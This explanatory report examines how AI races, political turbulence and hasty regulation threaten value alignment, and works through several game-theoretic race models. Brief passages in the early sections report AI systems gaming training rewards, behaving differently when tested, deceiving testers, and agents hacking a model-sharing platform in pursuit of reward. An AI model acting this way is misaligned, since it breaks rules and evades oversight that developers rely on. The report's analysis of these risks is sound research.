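# Global turbulence, arms races and hasty regulation as threats to building value-aligned AI

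## What value-aligned AI needs and what threatens it

Value-aligned AI reliably pursues what the people it serves value, even in situations that its developers, whether companies or state projects, did not foresee. Researchers disagree about how hard such a system is to build, especially at the level of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time. Much of their work assumes that a developer will have time to test a system and will be free to hold it back if the tests go badly.

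Three pressures could remove those conditions: competition between developers or states, political instability, and rules that governments adopt before anyone has examined their effects. How much harm each does is an open question. Competition can also improve products, a crisis can push governments to cooperate, and a quick rule may be better than none.

### The technical part and the normative part

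In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) divides value alignment into a technical problem and a normative one. The technical problem is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative problem is which values or principles it would be right to encode.

A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible does not mean regardless of the danger to people's lives. This example comes from *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), an interview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Getting the car to do what the passenger meant is a technical problem, but deciding how much risk it may impose on pedestrians so that the passenger can catch a flight is a normative one, in which other people also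 have a say.

The technical part is difficult because developers can reward behaviour but cannot directly see the goal that produces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this goes wrong in reinforcement learning, a central training method in which a score stands in for what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the score. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently once it is deployed. Testing is less useful because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

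*The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* (Perry, 2017), an announcement for a 2017 workshop, lists normative questions about whose values AI should follow, who decides whose preferences count, and who has the final say when values conflict. These questions arise before the engineering is finished. Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recalled a roboticist at that workshop who wanted the ethicists to just say what to implement. In the journal version of the paper, Gabriel argues that the normative and technical parts of alignment are interrelated, and that AI which follows instructions differs from AI which follows intentions, interests or values. For Gabriel, the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality.

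### Five requirements

Building value-aligned AI takes at least five things: time before deployment, work on safety, shared knowledge of failures, the ability to stop, and a process that the people affected can accept.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple calculation to argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development throughout, each generation of systems stays at the frontier for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Researchers who would have had twelve months to experiment on a generation have six, so they reach each new level of capability having learned less about safety.

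Advocates of speed argue that slower development would also delay safety work, because safety researchers need capable systems to study and perhaps to use as research assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true, but they care about how much researchers have learned by the time AI reaches each level of capability, whatever the date. Their argument would fail if racing drew so many more people and so much more computing power into safety that six months of racing produced as much safety research as twelve months at a normal pace. They expect the opposite, because fierce competition rewards work on capability.

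Safety effort means the time, staff and computing power that a developer spends on aligning a system and testing it. Computing power is the easiest to count. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its "Superalignment" team, which was to find ways to align much more capable systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, had not kept the promise. Competition is one of several possible reasons for the broken promise.

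Aviation is the usual model for sharing knowledge of failures. In a discussion of cooperation between developers, OpenAI notes that investigators always examine airline incidents in detail, and that the whole industry benefits commercially from this vigilance. Something similar is beginning in AI. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, each published a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues could then cite both reports as evidence that systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. If OpenAI had kept the incident to itself, other developers would have had to learn this from their own failures.

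The ability to stop matters because a warning is of little use to a developer that cannot act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares two changing levels. The *safety range* is the highest capability that a developer can handle safely, and the *capability frontier* is the capability it has actually reached. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier. Developers use risk evaluation to track both levels, and they have to hold back when the frontier is about to exceed the safety range. For example, an audit might find, a week before release, that a system deceives its testers. That finding is valuable if the developer can postpone the release, but not if it must go ahead because a rival is about to release its own system.

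The fifth requirement, an acceptable process, addresses the normative part of the problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes projects that ask representative samples of society, or the communities that AI affects most, for principles to guide training. This takes longer than having a few employees write the principles, and it requires the developer to be somewhat open about what it is building. A system built without such a process could still be fully aligned with its developer's intentions, but whether it served anyone else would depend on what those intentions were.

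### Races, turbulence and haste

A *race* is a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage, so each side gains from speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finishing line, which is why competition over GDP is not a race. In AI, the supposed finishing line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in most or all cognitive tasks, on the theory that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. It is disputable whether anyone is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, and Rendall and colleagues write in 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A race threatens both the time available before deployment and the effort put into safety, because a rival may finish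 first while a developer is still testing.

An *arms race* is a competition between states for military or strategic advantage. It discourages them from sharing what they know about AI failures, because a state that reveals how its systems fail also shows its rival where those systems are weak.

*Global turbulence* is political instability severe enough to disrupt governments or the relations between them. Dafoe's (2022) overview of AI governance groups it with inequality and authoritarianism in one of four clusters of extreme risk. Turbulence threatens the ability to stop, to the extent that stopping depends on governments being able to make and keep an agreement.

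*Hasty regulation* means rules that a government adopts before examining their target and effects, and without a workable way to correct them. It threatens the process that affected people can accept, because it skips the deliberation in which they could have objected. A legislature can act within weeks without being hasty if it has studied the problem beforehand and sets a date for review.

### Why both developers may race when neither wants to

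Developers can have reason to race even if none of them is reckless. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent than if both informed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adapt it to two developers, A and B, who can each proceed carefully or race. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

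| | B proceeds carefully | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A proceeds carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by racing. A gets more by racing in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by being careful.

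Both sides racing is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. If A switches to care while B still races, A drops from 2 to 0. Both would do better if both were careful, but that is not an equilibrium, since either could move from 3 to 4 by racing. This is why good intentions may not be enough, and why so many proposed remedies try to change what the other side will do or how much each side gains by racing.

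The equilibrium depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing, argue that its advocates underrate the danger of a race, and they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This does not change the equilibrium, because if B races, A still gets more by racing (1) than by holding back (0). If a race were dangerous enough to be worse than losing, with a payoff of −1, for example, A would do better to hold back once it knew that B was racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that the table treats B's choice as fixed. In reality, A's conduct affects whether B races, and a government can negotiate with a rival or try to deter it.

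The number 4 is also open to question. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene remarked that cutting corners on safety makes sense only to someone who expects a disproportionate share of the benefits. A developer that expected to share the benefits widely, or to suffer from an accident as much as anyone else, would put a smaller number in that cell.

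### Where the idea comes from

Brian Tomasik's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, is an early work linking international hostility to both the technical and the normative parts of alignment. Tomasik thought there was a decent chance that governments would be the first to build general AI, and argued that hostility between them would make them more willing to skimp on safety. Hostility could also narrow the circle of people whose values count, since a government in a cold war is unlikely to build a system that gives weight to what the enemy's citizens want.

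Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added that secrecy would keep competing teams from sharing what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik replied in a later revision of the essay that such teams would not share what they learn about capability either. Secrecy would then slow everyone down as well as make them less safe, and Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger.

That doubt is a good one. In Carlsmith's model, secrecy does harm if it holds back the safety range more than the capability frontier. It may do so because capability leaks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a model, and that competitors can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. A thief who obtains the model does not necessarily obtain the record of what went wrong during its development. But nobody in the exchange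 measured how much secrecy holds back safety compared with capability, so this is a guess.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements from a conference in California, included a race-avoidance principle that teams building AI should work together to avoid cutting corners on safety. Value alignment was a separate principle, and the one on arms races covered only lethal autonomous weapons. The race-avoidance principle had no means of enforcement, and the computer scientist Susan Craw told Conn that it would be quite difficult to police except by people accepting it.

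The same institute was also widening what it meant by value alignment. Its January 2017 survey of research topics, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, listed value alignment under "Validation", as a technical topic alongside avoiding reward hacking. About a year later, Lucas Perry and colleagues produced an interactive map, the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, with three branches: technical work, ethics and governance. The map's introduction says that value-aligned AI also depends on the "social/political context, rules, and policies" in which people build it. In the 2018 interview, Perry explained that the governance branch concerns a world in which safety research can proceed without a winner-take-all rush, and said that a race that cuts safety work is probably one of the biggest risks to the whole project. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi,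 2021) similarly objects that most technical discussion imagines one person and one AI system and leaves out society.

The term "aligned" is more useful if it describes only the AI system, with politics treated as one of the things that may help or hinder its developers. If value alignment also includes a calm political context, then a race harms alignment by definition, and there is no way to investigate whether it does in practice.

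### How the pressures could feed one another

The three pressures may also strengthen each other. Suppose relations between two leading states deteriorate. Each becomes more inclined to see AI as a weapon, as Tomasik expected, and presses its developers to hurry. This adds to the tension. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Hurried developers also have more accidents, and after a bad accident legislators pass whatever rule is at hand. If that rule binds developers in only one country and does little for safety, critics can argue that rules merely help the rival, and the next government repeals it to go faster.

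Every step in that story is plausible, but so is a story with the opposite ending, in which a frightening accident persuades both states to slow down. Tomasik thought that a race between governments could be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, because governments that recognised the danger might be able to impose a moratorium. The two stories lead to different predictions. If the pressures reinforce one another, safety effort should fall after political shocks and when a rival draws close, and rules written soon after an accident should work worse than rules written in calmer times.

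## Why competing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) quantifies the idea that a developer gives up safety when a rival gets close. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, its model lets a team give up any amount of safety, so one can calculate how much it will give up.

### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, its skill at building AI. The teams' capabilities are random and independent, with all values between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

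After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, including those that lost. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

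Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by 1, while differences in capability can raise it by as much as µ. With µ = 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice what any team could gain by abandoning safety. Armstrong and colleagues treat µ as the importance of capability compared with risk-taking, but it also measures how unequal the teams are. If a few developers have similar staff and chips, µ is low, even if staff and chips matter enormously.

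### Where the cutting stops

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. If the AI works, which happens with probability s, the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − e, so winning is worth an extra se. The cut therefore gains the team εse/µ. Its cost is that the team's own AI, if it wins, is more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team wins with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. As long as se/µ is larger than 1/n, every team has a reason to cut a little more. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

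s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) comes out above 1, the teams take full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

The n in this formula comes entirely from the downside of cutting safety. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team with many rivals seldom wins, so its own carelessness seldom determines whether the result is success or disaster.

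Next, suppose that each team knows only its own capability x. Weighing gain against risk as before for each value of x gives a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams take more precautions than weak ones because they will probably win anyway and would then face whatever risk they had taken.

If every team's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's lead and s its safety. To overtake, the second team has to drop its safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected utility would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least e. When the lead is below e, halving it halves the leader's safety.

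### A worked example

In a race with µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams turn out to have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it divides that by en − e + 1 = 2 to set its safety, which gives 0.7 and 0.5. The stronger team then wins by 0.7 to 0.5 on capability minus safety, with a 30% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead of 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

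Public information does more harm than private information here, but less when the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4. In that case, private information leaves a 10% risk, while under public information the leader can see its lead of 1.4 and takes full precautions.

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities that chance could produce. Under private information, the better of two draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. The general formula, for µ of at least en − e + 1, agrees:

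(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) = 4/12 = 1/3.

Under public information, for µ of at least e, the formula is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12.

With five teams, en − e + 1 is 5 and µ is below it, so the private-information risk becomes 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) = 1 − 10/30 = 2/3. The table gives the risk of disaster for this example and some variations.

| Teams | µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
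|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

The percentages show whether the risk rises or falls when a setting changes, but they are not forecasts, because the settings are round numbers.

### Capability and enmity

A higher µ never makes the race more dangerous. As µ approaches 0, cutting corners becomes the only way to get ahead, and the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would help to steer research towards approaches where skipping precautions adds little speed, though they think the technology mostly determines how much it adds. If one reads µ as inequality between teams, the same result means that the race is most dangerous when developers are evenly matched.

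Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every version of the model, and enmity is easier to influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. For companies, enmity depends largely on money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first isn't that large an advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

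Goodwill does not always remove the danger, though. As e approaches 0, the danger given by the private-information formula approaches 1/((n + 1)µⁿ), which for two teams and µ = 2 is 1/12, or about 8%. A weak team that took full precautions would lose to an even weaker team that took fewer, so it cuts some safety to stay ahead.

### The number of teams

With no information or public information, adding teams never lowers the risk and usually raises it. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five cuts the private-information risk from 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take chances when capabilities are private, and with µ = 6, five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. At µ = 2 and e = 1, where even a fairly strong team cuts corners, going from two teams to five doubles the risk.

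Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Their model includes nobody outside the teams, so it leaves out the disadvantage of letting one developer decide whose values the AI serves.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

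The 2013 model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it leaves out the question of whether it would be better if nobody did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues address this question. They find that above a critical number of firms, AGI becomes so risky that the expected value to a firm of achieving it goes from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on going faster.

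The critical number of firms also determines whether extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, each can also do more safety work, so the risk falls, whereas above the critical number it rises. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms, which is a reason to be careful with the general claim that less compute means more safety. However, this result comes from a theoretical working paper, and nobody knows which side of the critical number the industry is on.

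### What the teams know about one another

The risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about each other or themselves. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which true knowledge does harm. In 2013 they defended the assumption of such ignorance by pointing out that researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. The assumption is less accurate for developers that regularly release models and publish their test scores.

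Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other settings. Under private information, the risk is high only if every team is weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, a high risk only requires the second team to be close behind the leader, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is large. With two teams and e = 0.2, private information is more dangerous until µ reaches about 2.5.

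All this assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a score lead of 0.4, a state wins about 60% of the time at m = 1 and about 92% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the 2013 results return.

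Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because teams are less tempted to cut safety when doing so may not decide the winner. It also strengthens the case for openness. When capabilities are public, states compete less if they are far apart and ruthlessly if they are close together. Which effect is larger depends on m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6. Even without luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of roughly 49% for those settings whether information is public or private, so openness adds almost no risk there. The warning against sharing information about capability is much weaker than the 2013 model alone suggests.

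Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project, and it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Enmity rose along with decisiveness between 1940 and 1942, because the United States entered the war against Germany.

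Their contrast between missiles and satellites has a similar weakness. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built more than 1,000 by 1965. It had 40 in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Private information did lead a state that thought it was behind to race. But the number of missiles shows how hard the country competed and gives little evidence of whether its engineers skipped safety checks.

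### One winner, one decision and a known risk

The model has one winner, but the losers can still get something, because enmity can be small. Its assumption that only the winner's precautions count is stronger, since a losing team's tests and early versions can also cause accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well and find that both states then take less care. Part of the benefit of each state's precautions now comes when its rival wins, an outcome that a hostile state values little. In the two-team example with no information and no luck, where µ = 2 and e = 1, counting both teams' safety equally lowers equilibrium safety from 1 to 0.5 and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%.

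Each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real developer could slow down if its managers became convinced that their next system was dangerous, and its rivals could respond. Models in which rivals react to each other over time allow for this. It is also unclear whether governments adjust safety in small steps. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that states either pause completely (s = 1) or race at s = 0.85, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Safety cannot slide gradually towards zero under this assumption, but only because it sets a minimum of 0.85.

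*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that do not know whether their AI is safe. Each can deploy it now, which reveals the answer, or test it first and decide later. A firm that deploys early gets a larger share of the market, but the other can still enter and earn money, and either can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe.

Competition can still cause a rush. Both firms may deploy immediately for fear of losing the market, even if testing would reveal everything they could learn from deploying early. But competition can also make them wait too long. If the two systems are very similar and testing is unreliable, each firm would like the other to go first and find out whether the technology is safe. They may then deploy later than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the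 firms go from rushing to waiting too long. Once the risk is high enough, neither would deploy early even if they coordinated.

Firms may choose to wait, so competition doesn't necessarily make them rush. How much waiting helps depends on whether a firm can withdraw the product in time. Choi and colleagues assume that a withdrawn system does no further harm, which may be true of an unreliable chatbot but not of a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

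The 2013 model assumes that every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If teams have to guess instead, one that wrongly believes a precaution is useless will drop it and gain speed. When teams disagree about the danger, the winner is therefore more likely to be one that underestimates it.

### When safer technology invites more risk

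In the 2013 model, precautions only slow a team down. But some safety work helps a team compete, because customers prefer a system that does what they mean. Teams will do that work without encouragement, so the model applies best to the remaining precautions.

The model also implies that reducing how much safety slows a team down is always good. If a technical advance halves that slowdown, the effect is the same as doubling µ, and the risk falls or stays at zero. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that such an advance can raise the risk when states choose which version of a technology to deploy, and whether to deploy it at all.

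Two states play the game over many rounds, and each may learn more about the technology along the way. In every round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

In one example, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. Both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that reduced the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore make each deployment of the powerful version safer but would also lead both states to use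 it. Under the game's rules, the overall risk of disaster would rise from about 4% to about 17%.

This is *risk compensation*, taking more risks because each one has become less dangerous. It stops once the states are deploying the most powerful version at every stage, and any further improvement in safety is then a pure gain. Hostile states reach that point sooner because they are more willing to deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small advance until they can make a powerful weapon substantially safer, or should work on making a less powerful version attractive. They do not conclude that safety research is harmful. When there are several equilibria, their figures describe the least dangerous one, so a real race could go worse.

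In the same model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. A state that is behind can compete only by deploying technology at the limit of what it understands, but if it catches up, it can achieve the same power more safely. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk falls as the gap closes when enmity is high and the weaker technology has a decent chance of winning.

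## When rivals facing a shared danger slow down

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so none of them can slow down on condition that its rivals do the same. Some heads of AI companies say they would like to slow down on that condition. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

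Economists have tried to work out when developers would slow down on their own, given that a disaster would ruin all of them. This is called *pacing*, which means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up, and it includes pausing development entirely.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Capability is the total of past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1 and a year at half speed adds 0.5. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, similar to the safety range in Carlsmith's toy model. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. If g is 0.5, the threshold takes two years to rise by as much as capability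 does in one year of racing.

Neither developer is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. The hazard may rise with the distance above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety work catches up. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

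Until then, a developer's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. Each developer's profit grows by α − β a year if both race, and by g(α − β) a year if both pace at speed g.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose that the two developers are level, exactly at the threshold, and discount future profits at a rate r. Profits that grow at a rate x are worth 1/(r − x) times the current year's profit. Joint pacing at speed g keeps both developers at the threshold, where there is no hazard, so its value is

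P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Joint racing makes profits grow faster, but a disaster may end them at any time. A constant hazard λ lowers their value exactly as an increase of λ in the discount rate would, so the value of racing is

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, profits grow by 10% a year under racing and 5% under pacing. Racing is therefore worth the risk only if the annual hazard is below the five percentage points of growth it adds. At a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times the current year's profit and racing about 6.7 times. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, λ stands for the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

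The 5% figure depends heavily on how fast profits grow. If racing doubled both developers' profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and the hazard would have to reach 35% a year before pacing was worth more. But the model fits such rapid growth poorly, because it requires a discount rate above α − β. The model also counts only the developers' lost profits. Developers that cared about harm to others would be willing to pace at a lower hazard.

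### Three ranges of hazard

The comparison between P and R shows which joint outcome the developers prefer, but it is not the full equilibrium condition, because a developer also has to consider what happens if it slows down and its rival does not.

When both developers slow from racing to speed g, each loses (1 − g)α of its own growth but regains (1 − g)β because its rival also slows, which is why the condition contains α − β. If the rival keeps racing, the developer that slows regains nothing. A developer that is ahead, and so determines the hazard for both, then gains by slowing only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, which keeps α − β at 0.10, this second cutoff is 15% a year.

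| Effective hazard per year | Equilibrium strategies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Each developer can get more by racing than joint pacing offers |
| 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing | The best choice depends on what the other developer will do |
| Above 15% | Pacing | A developer that is ahead gains by slowing briefly even if its rival races |

Below 5%, a developer that races from the threshold can never fall behind, so it gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. Permanent pacing is worth less than that, so no threat can make the developer accept it.

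Between the cutoffs, whether a developer gains by slowing down depends on whether its rival does the same. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer at the threshold is slightly ahead. If it slows down, and its rival catches up and then slows down too, both are safe from then on. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Developers can sustain pacing in this range if each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. The threat is credible because, once one developer races, racing is the other's best response.

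The label "pacing" is too strong for the top range, because the theorem shows that level developers pause only if they are not too far above the threshold. Otherwise they would lose too much by waiting for safety work, so they race permanently. In the example with a 15% discount rate, they would wait up to about 3.2 years at a constant hazard of 10%, and up to about 5.2 years at 20%. Pacing is therefore easiest to start early, before the developers are far ahead of safety work.

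Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient developers all favour pacing, so two ways of making AI safer can have opposite effects on the race. Speeding up safety work raises g, so developers give up less by waiting for it. Making systems less dangerous above the threshold lowers the hazard, which makes racing more attractive. If researchers cut the hazard in the example from 6% to 4% a year, developers could no longer sustain pacing, which had carried no risk. Ten years of racing at 4% carries a 33% risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation in a different model.

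The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. In part of the middle range, including the example with a 10% hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the developers take turns developing past the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk that pacing would avoid.

### A scenario with numbers

Fudenberg and Koh show when a race can slow down, but they do not estimate how much faster it goes than it should. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates this for a scenario with three developers. Each divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5%, and each developer chooses a share for capability research that it keeps throughout.

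The scenario covers a *takeoff period*, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, so even a developer that devotes very little of it to capability research eventually reaches the end of this period. Safety knowledge also accumulates, and one year's worth reduces the hazard at every later capability level by about 64%. A slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it is also exposed to the remaining danger there for longer.

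If any of the three developers causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize and each keeps some value of its own. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer one year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% when all three are level.

Two forces make the developers go faster than they would if they maximised their joint value. One is the contest for the prize, because a head start shifts the prize from one developer to another, which greatly benefits the winner but adds nothing to their joint value. The other is the *hazard externality*. A catastrophe would harm all three developers, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

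Gan measures both by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. Under a *common rule*, one limit on speed that binds every developer, delay is worthwhile until another month would lower the cumulative hazard by only r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. For a developer in a race the figure is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A racing developer therefore turns down a month of delay unless it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much as under the common rule.

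| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

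The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the damage gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. With either force alone, the developers would spend only a few percent of their compute on capability research.

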